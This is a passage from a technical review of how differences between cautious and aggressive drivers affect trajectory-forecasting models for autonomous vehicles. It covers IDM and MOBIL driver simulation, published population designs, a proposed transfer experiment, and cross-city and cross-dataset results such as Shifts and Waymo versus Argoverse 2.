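Part of the failure may come from input scaling, because the forecasters kept the means and standard deviations calculated on highD. If the mean speed there were 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 6, a car in a jam at 6 metres per second would enter the network as −4, far outside the usual range. Recalculating the scaling might help, but it would not teach the network how drivers behave in a jam.

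The 2021 study found a similar weakness in a model that estimates traffic speed along a road from data on a few vehicles. The model did worse on a stretch of US-101 with long periods of very slow traffic, which its simulated training data did not include.

Neither result comes from splitting one dataset by speed. The highD and NGSIM datasets differ in country, roads and recording method as well as traffic. The slow drivers are also not necessarily cautious, since a traffic jam slows aggressive drivers too.

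## Simulating populations of aggressive and cautious drivers

Recordings seldom show aggressive and cautious drivers on the same road in the same traffic. In a simulator, a researcher can simulate the same road twice and change only the drivers. The usual method gives every simulated car a formula for its acceleration and varies the parameters from driver to driver.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

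The most common formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in 2000 in a study of congested traffic. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and Δv, the speed at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2√(a · b))

Here s* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment. The other five symbols are the style parameters.

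| Parameter | Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | v₀ | The speed at which the driver stops accelerating on an empty road |
| Time headway | T | The seconds of travel the driver wants between the two cars |
| Minimum gap | s₀ | The distance the driver keeps in a standing queue |
| Maximum acceleration | a | The acceleration from rest on an empty road |
| Comfortable braking | b | How hard the driver is willing to brake for a slower car |

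The term (v / v₀)⁴ stays small until the car is fairly close to its desired speed. At half that speed it is 1/16, so a driver on an empty road still uses 94 percent of the maximum acceleration. The term (s* / s)² grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If the gap equals s*, the term is 1, which cancels all the acceleration.

Comfortable braking matters only when one car is catching up with another. A low value makes s* larger, so the driver starts to brake earlier and more gently.

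### Two drivers at 20 metres per second

Suppose a cautious and an aggressive driver each follow a car that holds 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Once a driver has settled behind the other car, both the acceleration and Δv are zero, and the formula gives

gap = (s₀ + v · T) / √(1 − (v / v₀)⁴).

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 25 m/s | 35 m/s |
| Time headway | 2.0 s | 0.8 s |
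| Minimum gap | 3 m | 1 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| s₀ + v · T | 43 m | 17 m |
| (v / v₀)⁴ | 0.410 | 0.107 |
| Settled gap | 56 m | 18 m |
| Speed after 5 s on an empty road | 22.4 m/s | 29.1 m/s |
| Distance after 5 s on an empty road | 106.4 m | 124.6 m |

The cautious driver settles well beyond 43 metres because a car at 80 percent of its desired speed has little reason to close up.

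In the last two rows, the car ahead turns off and leaves the road empty. The cautious driver initially accelerates at 0.59 metres per second squared and the aggressive one at 2.23, and after five seconds they are 18 metres apart. The earlier formula, ½ · Δa · t², gives 20.5 metres for the initial difference in acceleration. This is slightly too high because both drivers accelerate less as they approach their desired speeds.

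The two drivers can also react in opposite ways to the same situation. At 30 metres behind another car, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the cautious driver brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and the aggressive driver accelerates at 1.4. A forecaster given only current positions and speeds could not predict which would happen. Swapping one population for the other would therefore cause a conditional shift as well as a covariate shift.

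If the car ahead is travelling at only 10 metres per second, and each driver's comfortable braking rate equals their maximum acceleration, the cautious driver wants a gap of 143 metres and the aggressive driver wants 57. The aggressive driver therefore starts to slow down much later.

### Changing lanes

IDM controls speed within a lane. For lane changes, simulators often add a rule called MOBIL, which Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, use for merging. The driver compares accelerations with and without the lane change, all calculated with IDM, and moves if

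own gain + C · (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold.

C is a politeness factor between 0 and 1. A safety condition rules out any change that would force the new follower to brake too hard.

Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.8 metres per second squared, lower that of the car behind in the new lane by 1.2, and raise that of the car behind in the old lane by 0.2. The model multiplies the other cars' net loss of 1.0 by the driver's politeness and subtracts it from the driver's gain. If the threshold for changing lanes is 0.2, a driver with a politeness of 0.1 changes lanes, since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while a driver with a politeness of 0.9 stays, since 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

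Arbabi and colleagues also use a driver's politeness, C, to decide whether a driver on the main road yields to a car on the slip road. The driver yields if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than C times the driver's own. If the merging car is three seconds from the merge point and the driver is four seconds away, a driver with a politeness of 0.9 yields and one with 0.5 does not. An impolite driver makes the merging car wait, so politeness also affects the motion of other cars.

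### Building a population

The simplest population has a few fixed types of driver. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, put 33 cars on a simulated oval racetrack and randomly assigned each to one of four classes. The last column adds the gap at which each class would settle behind a car travelling at 8 metres per second.

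| Class | Desired speed | Minimum gap | Time headway | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Gap at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 25 m |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 3 m |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 3 m |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 19 m |

Only the desired speed varies within a class, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The tailgater and the speeder separate two habits that the aggressive class combines. If a forecaster predicts speeders poorly but tailgaters well, the problem is speed and acceleration rather than short gaps.

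To see how clearly the driver classes differed, Morton and Kochenderfer ran separate simulations in which every car belonged to the same class. In mixed traffic, an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one has to drive slowly, so the recorded path shows little of the aggressive driver's style.

Arbabi and colleagues use a continuous scale instead of classes. They draw an aggressiveness level ψ for each driver uniformly between 0 and 1. They then draw each IDM parameter's position between its timid and aggressive extremes from a Beta distribution on [0, 1] with shape parameters 15ψ and 15(1 − ψ). Its mean is ψ, and its standard deviation is √(ψ(1 − ψ) / 16). The table shows the resulting mean and standard deviation for two levels.

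| | Timid extreme | ψ = 0.2 | ψ = 0.8 | Aggressive extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 15 | 17 ± 1 | 23 ± 1 | 25 |
| Time headway (s) | 2 | 1.7 ± 0.15 | 0.8 ± 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 5 | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 2 | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 4 |
| Maximum braking (m/s²) | 2 | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 4 |

A driver who likes high speeds therefore usually likes short gaps too, but not always to the same degree. The number 15, which Arbabi and colleagues call the precision, determines how closely the parameters agree. For a precision φ, the correlation between any two positions across the population is (φ + 1) / (φ + 3), which is 0.89 at a precision of 15. Speeders who keep long gaps are very rare at that precision. A precision of 1 would lower the correlation to 0.5 and make them much more common. Arbabi and colleagues do not derive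 the value of 15 from recorded drivers, so the strength of the link between speeding and tailgating is an assumption.

*IntersectionZoo* comes closer to a real population. In it, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) simulate 16,334 signalised intersections from ten American cities, as a benchmark for automated cars that drive so as to cut emissions. The human drivers follow IDM, with parameters estimated from CitySim, a set of drone recordings of real traffic. The estimation works as follows:

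1. Start with a broad distribution over the logarithms of the five parameters, which keeps the parameters themselves positive.
2. For each recorded moment, use IDM to predict the car's speed one time step later.
3. Treat the difference between predicted and recorded speed as random error, and shift probability towards the parameters that make the recorded speeds likely.
4. Do this separately for cars and for heavy vehicles. CitySim does not label vehicle types, so length has to distinguish them, and trucks and buses share one distribution.
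5. Draw each simulated driver's parameters from the result.

The method estimates the parameters jointly, so their correlations come from the recordings. But the published equations contain only one set of parameters for all drivers of a vehicle type. A distribution over that set describes uncertainty about a typical driver, not variation between drivers, and with enough data it would shrink almost to a point even if half the drivers were tailgaters. If Jayawardana and colleagues applied the equations as printed, their simulated drivers are probably too alike. A hierarchical version would avoid this by estimating parameters for each driver and their spread across the population.

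Jayawardana and colleagues note that driving differs between regions, such as the US and Britain, but describe a single calibration for all ten cities. Moving from simulated Salt Lake City to simulated Atlanta therefore changes the roads and traffic but not the drivers' habits.

### Style settings in common simulators

*IntersectionZoo* runs in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that can assign different driver parameters to different vehicles. *A Scoring Method for Driving Safety Credit Using Trajectory Data* (2018) used SUMO to generate 22,631 drivers in twelve hand-designed styles, each with a fixed share of the population. The study recommends paying more attention to the differences between styles than to the parameter values. That is reasonable for its purpose of ranking drivers by safety, but a forecaster's error in metres depends on the values themselves.

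*Driver Dojo* (2022) also uses SUMO but takes a broader approach. It defines distributions over 34 parameters, including time headway, pushiness and a tendency to overlook others at junctions, and draws 200 sets of values from them. Each new car receives one of these sets at random. The aim is a wide mixture of drivers, so there are no separate aggressive and cautious populations, but a researcher could create them by sorting the 200 sets.

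*B-GAP* (2020) sets a target score for how aggressive a driver's path should look, using a measure called CMetric, then simulates the driver and compares the result with the target. If a driver who should be aggressive scores too low, the method lowers politeness, raises acceleration and tries again. This connects the parameters to visible behaviour, but the simulated population can only be as realistic as CMetric.

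The simulated drivers can also be neural networks. *HAD-Gen* (2025) has separate cautious, normal and aggressive policies for motorway driving. Its aggressive policy has a median time headway below two seconds and keeps closer to other vehicles, as expected. But its cautious policy has a median speed of about 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and its distinguishing feature is its steady speed. Traffic generated by the cautious policy would therefore be a poor test of how a forecaster handles slow drivers.

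People can drive simulated vehicles themselves in CARLA, an open-source simulator with realistic graphics and vehicle physics. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 participants drove 55 routes under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. The conservative instruction was to keep a low target speed and yield whenever possible. The aggressive one was to drive as fast as possible without crashing, to tailgate and to cut off merging vehicles. Mean speeds on the same routes were 16 km/h under the conservative instruction, 21 km/h under the neutral one and 28 km/h under the aggressive one. These differences come from human driving rather than a formula, but the participants were following instructions, and a naturally cautious person told to tailgate may still do it differently from a habitual tailgater.

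Another option in CARLA is to change the target speed of a single car. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, let a car drive normally for two seconds, then assign it a random target speed between 0 and 30 metres per second, a sideways shift of its route, or both. In one of their two datasets, the altered car carries the cameras. In the other, it is a neighbour that starts within about 15 metres of the camera car. The cars reach much higher accelerations than those in nuScenes.

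These data were made to train a video generator to depict crashes, and each run ends shortly after a collision or a departure from the road. The sideways shift can reach 200 metres, far outside ordinary driving. A study of driving style would keep the random target speeds, drop the sideways shift and let the runs continue.

### Aggressive drivers and adversarial ones

Some simulators use "aggressive" for a car that tries to cause a crash. In *HUGSIM*, a simulator with photorealistic images, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) give ordinary cars IDM on nuScenes roads and a constant speed elsewhere. Their aggressive cars choose a path in three steps:

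1. Generate many paths that the car could physically drive.
2. Predict where the autonomous vehicle and the other cars will go.
3. Choose the path that passes closest to the autonomous vehicle, with a penalty for hitting anyone else.

The car repeats this as it drives, so it can correct its aim. To weaken the attack, the simulator can choose at random among the best few paths or update the plan less often.

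An aggressive IDM driver prefers high speeds and short gaps but brakes harder as the gap closes, and it would drive the same way if any other car replaced the autonomous vehicle. An adversarial car specifically targets the autonomous vehicle. It need not drive fast, since its best attack could be to stop in front of that vehicle.

Adversarial cars help find situations, however rare, in which a planner fails. They don't show how much average prediction error rises in a city with more aggressive drivers, because no city's drivers all target one vehicle. Training on adversarial cars could even do harm if the forecaster learns to predict attacks from ordinary drivers.

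### A transfer test in both directions

A full experiment would train one forecaster on cautious traffic and another on aggressive traffic, then test each on both. It could run as follows:

1. Define the populations. With the scheme of Arbabi and colleagues, cautious drivers could have aggressiveness levels from 0 to 0.3 and aggressive drivers levels from 0.7 to 1. Their average desired speeds would be 16.5 and 23.5 metres per second.
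2. Prepare a large set of scenes with fixed roads, routes, signal timings and vehicle sizes, and run each scene once with each population. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems in CARLA, uses the same principle and pairs every altered route with an unaltered one at the same location.
3. Set aside some scenes for testing, and make three training sets of equal size from the rest: cautious traffic, aggressive traffic and half of each.
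4. Train the same forecaster on each set, at least five times with different random starting weights.
5. Test every forecaster on the held-back scenes of both populations.

This produces six average errors:

| | Tested on cautious | Tested on aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cautious | E(C → C) | E(C → A) |
| Trained on aggressive | E(A → C) | E(A → A) |
| Trained on both | E(M → C) | E(M → A) |

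As before, the effect of the shift is the difference in error between two forecasters on the same test scenes: E(C → A) − E(A → A) in one direction and E(A → C) − E(C → C) in the other.

The mixed training set tests whether adding aggressive drivers to the training data is an effective remedy. If E(M → A) is close to E(A → A), it solves most of the problem. If E(M → A) is clearly higher, the forecaster may have been trained on too few aggressive examples, or it may be averaging over drivers it can't tell apart. Training another forecaster on only the aggressive half of the mixed set would help to separate these explanations.

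Because aggressive drivers travel faster, the experimenter needs to decide in advance whether the two populations will have equal inflow or equal traffic density. If 1,200 cars an hour enter a road, there are 22 cars per kilometre at 15 metres per second but only 13 at 25 metres per second. Equal inflow therefore gives the aggressive population emptier roads, while equal density means that more aggressive cars enter per hour. Either choice is reasonable, so it would be sensible to run the experiment both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

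The control can mix cautious and aggressive drivers across scenes or within them. Using only one type of driver in each scene matches the test scenes. Mixing both types within a scene is more realistic, but aggressive drivers then get stuck behind cautious ones, so the training set contains less aggressive motion than one would expect from the number of aggressive drivers.

A simulator also lets researchers change only the target vehicle's driving style or only that of its neighbours, which recordings rarely allow. If forecasting error rises when aggressive drivers surround an ordinary target, the interaction between cars is responsible. Varying headway and desired speed separately, as in the tailgater and speeder classes, would show which habit causes the failures.

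The scores should include log loss or Brier-FDE as well as minFDE, for the same reason as at the yellow light. Uncertainty estimates should treat each simulated run as one observation. Twenty cars in the same queue slow down together, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent cars.

### The nearest published experiments

No preprint from 2024 to 2026 appears to report this experiment with a motion forecaster in CARLA, SUMO or highway-env (a simple motorway simulator). De Vita and colleagues used simulated traffic, but their test separated safe episodes from collisions rather than one driving style from another. The closest studies test systems that drive a car, and most change something other than driving style.

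*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has the most similar design. It tests planners in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, and in a mixture where each surrounding car is randomly assigned one of the three styles. All the simulated drivers use the same neural network, so they differ only in their style setting. But the experiment varies only the test traffic and does not train a separate planner or forecaster for each style.

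*Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varies the traffic in which driving policies train. A policy trained among conservative and aggressive IDM drivers often collided with drivers that had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A policy trained with both IDM and learned drivers did well with both, and also did better with drivers unlike either. Training on both ends of a style scale therefore does not guarantee good results with drivers who differ in some other way. The same could be true of forecasters, although a policy's failures can come from bad choices as well as bad predictions.

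*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) replaced some of the cars in two learned populations with rule-based drivers that used IDM and similar models. The cars in one population had learned independently, while those in the other had learned by coordinated policy optimization (CoPO), with varying weight on their neighbours' rewards. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the five road layouts.

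| Share replaced | Independent, tollgate | Independent, parking lot | CoPO, tollgate | CoPO, parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 61.1 | 86.1 | 65.0 |
| 25% | 43.6 | 56.1 | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 42.4 | 54.2 | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| 75% | 40.2 | 49.7 | 84.7 | 38.5 |

At the tollgate, replacing a quarter of the cars almost halved the independent population's success rate but hardly changed the CoPO population's. The study concludes that varied training makes drivers more robust. In the parking lot, however, the CoPO population did worse than the independent one when three quarters of the cars were replaced. At the roundabout, CoPO's success rate fell to 63.3 percent with half the cars replaced, then rose to 71.3 percent with three quarters replaced, so some of the differences are probably noise. The rule-based drivers are also a different kind of driver from the learned ones, not just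 more or less aggressive.

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves a driving policy from urban speeds to as much as 90 km/h and onto new types of road. The policy's view extends only 96 metres ahead. At 90 km/h the car covers that distance in 3.8 seconds, and if an oncoming car appeared there at the same speed, the two would meet in 1.9 seconds. A failure in this test could therefore come from the speed, the type of road or the short view.

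*IntersectionZoo* tests two reinforcement-learning methods on a transfer from Salt Lake City to Atlanta, and both performed poorly. They had already performed poorly in Salt Lake City, and the driver model does not appear to change between the cities, so the poor transfer result is not evidence about driving style.

*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), is the only study in this group that evaluates a forecaster. Twelve volunteers, one of whom withdrew, drove in a CARLA simulator. The simulator occasionally made a nearby car cut in, merge recklessly or brake hard, and recorded how the volunteers tried to avoid a crash. The 22.5 hours of driving yielded 1,879 usable events.

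Wang and colleagues report that MTR, the forecaster from the earlier hold-out experiments, had an average error of 0.516 metres on ordinary Waymo scenes and 1.940 metres on their dangerous scenes. They had retrained MTR on the dangerous scenes, so the higher error, which they present as a sharp loss of performance, reflects the difficulty of those scenes rather than the effect of a change in drivers.

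The figure of 1.940 also matches only the group of events that ended in a collision within five seconds.

| Outcome | Share of events | MTR, minADE |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 62% | 0.888 m |
| Collision within 1 s | 14% | 0.123 m |
| Collision within 2 s | 13% | 0.593 m |
| Collision within 5 s | 11% | 1.940 m |

If the test events followed the same mix, the overall error would be about 0.85 metres, less than half the headline figure. The forecast horizon also affects the comparison. The error for a collision within one second is small partly because the forecast covers so little time. The data could still be used for a transfer test, in which a forecaster trained on the volunteers' ordinary driving between hazards is tested on their evasive manoeuvres, with the retrained MTR as the control.

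### Regular drivers and arbitrary parameters

Rule-based traffic can be fairly realistic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) finds that SUMO reaches 86.9 percent of the best data-driven simulator's realism score with about 0.001 percent of its model size. With some added randomness, SUMO can also reproduce the yellow-light problem. In three runs from the same starting situation, the same car stopped at the light once and drove through twice.

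Basic IDM has no such randomness. Its drivers react instantly, never look away, and always respond to the same gap and speed in the same way, so their style is unusually easy to identify. On an empty road at 20 metres per second, the cautious driver in the worked example gains 0.6 metres per second in the first second, while the aggressive one gains 2.2. A forecaster trained on both could learn to tell them apart almost perfectly from one second of history. It would do worse on real roads, so simulation probably makes mixed training look more effective than it is.

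This regularity may partly explain why Kujanpää and colleagues could not match the NGSIM recordings with IDM, even with separate parameters for each driver. Arbabi and colleagues keep each driver's parameters fixed during a simulated run, but acknowledge that people are often less consistent. *Driver Dojo* adds unexpected events such as emergency braking, which make traffic less predictable, though not necessarily in the way human drivers are.

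The choice of parameters may matter even more. The pairs of drivers described above differ greatly in how far the aggressive driver is ahead of the cautious one five seconds after both start from rest on an empty road.

| Source of the parameters | Cautious driver travels | Aggressive driver travels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12 m | 31 m | 19 m |
| Arbabi and colleagues, extremes | 25 m | 49 m | 24 m |
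| Morton and Kochenderfer | 12 m | 61 m | 48 m |

A transfer test with the last pair could easily produce twice the error of a test with the second pair, although both errors would be attributed to aggressive driving. The aggressive class of Morton and Kochenderfer accelerates at up to 5 metres per second squared, enough to reach 100 km/h in about six seconds, and follows with a headway of a quarter of a second. An IDM driver can safely follow that closely because it reacts instantly, but a person could not. These parameters suit an experiment on distinguishing driver classes, where a large contrast helps, but they are too extreme for estimating the error to expect on the road.

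The transfer test would be more informative if it were run at several distances between the populations, from a small difference in style to a large one. Added error could then be plotted against, for example, the Wasserstein distance between the two speed distributions. A researcher could measure that distance between two groups of real drivers on similar roads and use the curve to roughly estimate the added error. If the curve stayed flat up to that distance, the speed difference would probably add little error. The estimate would not be worth much, however, unless the test included realistic noise.

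## Evidence from identified drivers and from different cities

Simulated drivers usually keep the same parameters throughout a run, while real drivers vary from trip to trip. Some recordings identify the driver, so researchers can compare drivers and measure how well a forecaster predicts each one's motion. Other recordings cover several cities, so researchers can train a forecaster in one city and test it in another.

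### How stable a driver's style is

If driving style is a lasting tendency, it should reappear when the same person drives again. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), participants drove four times in a simulator, with varying shares of automated trucks in the traffic. Stable differences between participants accounted for 52 to 61 percent of the variance in the main driving measures. Road layout, the share of automated trucks and the order of the drives together accounted for 2 to 10 percent.

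If drivers account for 55 percent of the variance, conditions for 5 percent, and variation within the same person for the other 40 percent, then two drives by one person under the same conditions would have a correlation of 55/95, or 0.58. The average of four earlier drives would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the next one. Past driving would therefore be a useful but far from perfect guide to a person's style.

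The figures are probably lower on real roads, where traffic and weather vary much more than in a simulator. Some of the stable differences between participants may come from how well they cope with the simulator, since simulator sickness varied even more between participants than driving did. On average, participants drove faster and followed more closely in later drives, which is consistent with them getting used to the equipment.

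*From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) tests how stable each vehicle's driving style is in recorded traffic, using a style value computed from the average size of the vehicle's jerk and how much the jerk varies. The study's measure of how much this value changed during the recording was below 30 percent for more than 90 percent of human drivers, but around 60 percent for some. As in the NGSIM test by Kujanpää and colleagues, traffic and position errors stay much the same throughout a recording, which could explain some of this stability.

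### Forecast errors in everyday driving

The naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans between 2010 and 2013. Khakzar, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Driver influence on vehicle trajectory prediction*, trained a forecaster on these data that takes the surrounding traffic into account. They then compared its errors with two descriptions of the driver:

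- a profile based on the driver's answers to a questionnaire
- measured driving in the scene itself, including speed, acceleration, jerk, time headway and the gap in metres

In *Driver influence on vehicle trajectory prediction*, prediction error was significantly higher when the driver behaved riskily. It also varied with traffic density, the driver's age group and gender, and whether the driver was doing a secondary task. Measured driving behavior mattered more than the driver's questionnaire profile. The paper's highlights list traffic density and secondary tasks as the most influential factors.

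This is some of the most direct evidence that forecasting error depends on the driver, but it doesn't show that driving style is the reason. A secondary task such as using a phone can make both cautious and aggressive drivers drive erratically. The driving measurements also come from the same scenes as the forecasts, so the evidence may be circular in the same way as Zheng and colleagues' comparison of style classes.

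Of the two descriptions, only the questionnaire covers the driver's general habits, and it mattered less. Momentary behaviour may therefore affect forecasting more than lasting style does. But self-reports correlate only modestly with actual driving, so a real effect of style could be hard to detect with a questionnaire.

Khakzar and colleagues did not exclude risky drivers from the training data, so the comparison does not measure distribution shift. A statistically significant increase in error may also still be small in metres.

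SHRP2 could support a better test because it contains many trips by the same people. A researcher could rank drivers by their speed and headway on some of their trips, then train one forecaster on cautious drivers and another on an equal amount of data from aggressive drivers. The researcher would then test both forecasters on aggressive drivers left out of training, using trips that were not used to rank them. The style labels would therefore not depend on the paths being predicted.

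### Known drivers at a yellow light

Knowing who is driving can help predict whether a car will stop at a yellow light. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024) used a simulator based on CARLA to record people's decisions in the dilemma zone, the stretch of road before a signal where a driver could reasonably stop or go. A transformer model that received the driver's personal characteristics was 3.7 to 12.6 percent more accurate than a version without them.

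The two hypothetical towns from earlier show roughly how much knowing each driver's style could improve predictions. In the first town, where 20 percent of drivers accelerate, always predicting braking is correct 80 percent of the time. Predicting braking for cautious drivers and acceleration for aggressive ones would be correct 87 percent of the time. In the second town, where 60 percent accelerate, knowing the style would raise accuracy from 60 to 73 percent. These gains of 7 and 13 percentage points are roughly as large as those in the simulator, even though the generic model there was also given data on how each car approached the light.

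So the recent path alone probably doesn't reveal everything useful about the driver. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) starts from the same assumption and describes each driver with a profile based on past behaviour. However, both versions of the 2024 model predict whether a driver will stop or go, not the vehicle's position in metres. An autonomous vehicle would also rarely know who is driving the car next to it.

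### From Moscow to other cities

Malinin and colleagues trained their baseline forecasters on Moscow scenes from the Shifts dataset with no rain or snow. The development set adds Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel, and the final evaluation set adds Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in Michigan. The data from the new places include rain and snow.

One of the baselines is a recurrent neural network that learns to copy recorded driving. The table gives results for an average of five such networks, scored on up to five predicted paths. The weighted final error is the average final error across the predicted paths, weighted by the model's confidence in each.

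| New test places | Measure | Moscow | New places | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | minFDE | 1.617 m | 1.976 m | 22% |
| | Weighted final error | 2.210 m | 2.551 m | 15% |
| | Corrected log loss | 56.9 | 91.5 | 34.7 points |
| Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | minFDE | 1.636 m | 2.278 m | 39% |
| | Weighted final error | 2.238 m | 2.957 m | 32% |
| | Corrected log loss | 57.8 | 95.0 | 37.3 points |

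Every baseline did worse in the new places. For Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, minFDE rose by 31 to 40 percent. The forecasters' own uncertainty estimates were little help in detecting the shifted data. Malinin and colleagues reported AUROC scores between 0.49 and 0.53 for this task, where 0.5 is chance level.

The distance score minFDE rose almost twice as much in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, while log loss rose by about the same amount in both groups. One possible explanation is that the closest candidate path stayed fairly accurate in the second group, but the model gave very little probability to what drivers actually did.

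Yandex's test fleet recorded all of these data, so differences in sensors and labelling are less likely to explain the gap than they would be between two companies' datasets. Roads and weather are much more serious alternative explanations. Rain can change how the same people drive, and a forecaster trained only in dry conditions may predict that they will slow down later than they do. The main results also pool the cities in each group and do not break down errors by driving style.

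It is also unclear how much of the gap arises because traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor is harder to predict, since no forecaster was trained in either city. *STEP* (2025) includes a control trained in the test setting, but for a different transfer. It tests three groups of forecasters of the same design on German roundabouts from the rounD dataset: some trained on Argoverse 2, some trained on other rounD data, and some trained on Argoverse 2 and then briefly retrained on rounD. The transfer still changes the road type and recording method along with the drivers.

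### Between Waymo and Argoverse 2

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained forecasting models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. To make the datasets comparable, they used five seconds of history to predict the next 4.1 seconds, chose one target per scene, and kept only the map features that both datasets contain.

They tested QCNet (7.6 million parameters), Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) and their own model, EP (345,000). EP describes paths as polynomials, which are smooth curves defined by a few numbers. One version, EP-Q, learns to predict all road users in a scene equally, while another, EP-F, prioritizes the target.

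Forecasters trained on Waymo had a 49 to 74 percent higher minFDE over six paths (measured in metres) on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, even though Waymo provided 472,235 training scenes and Argoverse 2 only 199,908. The paper's figures also allow a comparison with forecasters trained on Argoverse 2, which separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test data.

| | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Due to shift | Due to difficulty |
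|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.696 | 1.212 | 0.701 | 0.511 | 0.005 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 | 1.369 | 0.792 | 0.577 | −0.037 |
| EP-F | 0.825 | 1.333 | 0.865 | 0.468 | 0.040 |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.196 | 0.922 | 0.274 | 0.120 |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the change of dataset. The true share may be larger, since the forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 had less than half as many training scenes. The QCNet result is less certain because Yao and colleagues ran out of memory on the Waymo data and had to limit that model to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements.

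The two directions look very different when the forecaster may offer only one path. EP-Q's average error fell by 0.022 metres when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 0.643 metres in the opposite direction. Comparing forecasters on the same test data removes most of this asymmetry:

- On Waymo, the forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 has an error of 1.139 metres and the one trained on Waymo has 0.821, a difference of 0.318.
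- On Argoverse 2, the forecaster trained on Waymo has an error of 1.464 metres and the one trained on Argoverse 2 has 1.161, a difference of 0.303.

The shift raised EP-Q's error about equally in both directions, and the raw figures differ because Argoverse 2 is harder to predict. With equal amounts of training data, moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 would probably have raised the error more than the reverse. The error of the forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 was still 39 percent higher on Waymo than that of a forecaster trained on Waymo, so its apparent success is misleading.

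### What changes besides the drivers

Yao and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences between the two datasets in the forecasting task and in the noise in the recordings. They leave the cause open and do not attribute the gap to driving style.

The task differs partly because the forecasts start at different points. Extending Waymo's usual history from 1.1 seconds to five puts some of the interesting behaviour in the input, so the remaining future is easier to predict.

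To test this, Yao and colleagues divided the distance each vehicle travelled in 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at constant speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second scores 1 if it keeps its speed, 1.2 if it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared throughout, and 0.8 if it brakes at the same rate. In the Waymo data, the scores were more widely spread when the forecast began after 1.1 seconds than when it began after 5 seconds.

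The drivers and recordings were the same in both cases, but the later starting point made the driving to be predicted look calmer. A researcher comparing driving styles between datasets by measuring acceleration in the future trajectories could easily mistake this difference for a more cautious population.

Noise could also make a forecaster trained on Waymo less accurate on Argoverse 2, whose recorded positions are noisier. Suppose each position is off by about 2 centimetres. A forecaster that estimates speed from the last two positions, a tenth of a second apart, would typically be off by 0.28 metres per second, which adds up to 1.2 metres after 4.1 seconds. Fitting a straight line to the last second of positions would reduce this to about 8 centimetres. This kind of averaging helps less on cleaner data, so a network trained on such data may not learn it and may do badly on noisy data even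 if the drivers are identical.

The datasets also differ in which vehicles they include. *Mind the Noise* (2026) notes that Argoverse 2 combines observations from a fleet of vehicles and includes road users up to 250 metres from the recording car, some of them out of its sight. A car on the road would need radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment to know about the ones it cannot see.

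Waymo and Argoverse 2 were both recorded in American cities, so their drivers should be more alike than those of Moscow and Tel Aviv. Yet minFDE rose more between Waymo and Argoverse 2 than between Moscow and the final Shifts test cities. This comparison is rough because the forecasters and time horizons differ, but it suggests that differences in scene selection, maps and recording can produce a large gap without much change in driving style. The published results do not allow a reliable estimate of how much of either gap is due to style.

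*UniTraj* (2024) includes a comparison with fewer of these complications. It tests forecasters across datasets and also across cities within nuPlan, a large dataset originally made for planning. The data format is the same for every city, although roads and traffic still differ.

### Speed and forecasting error in the same places

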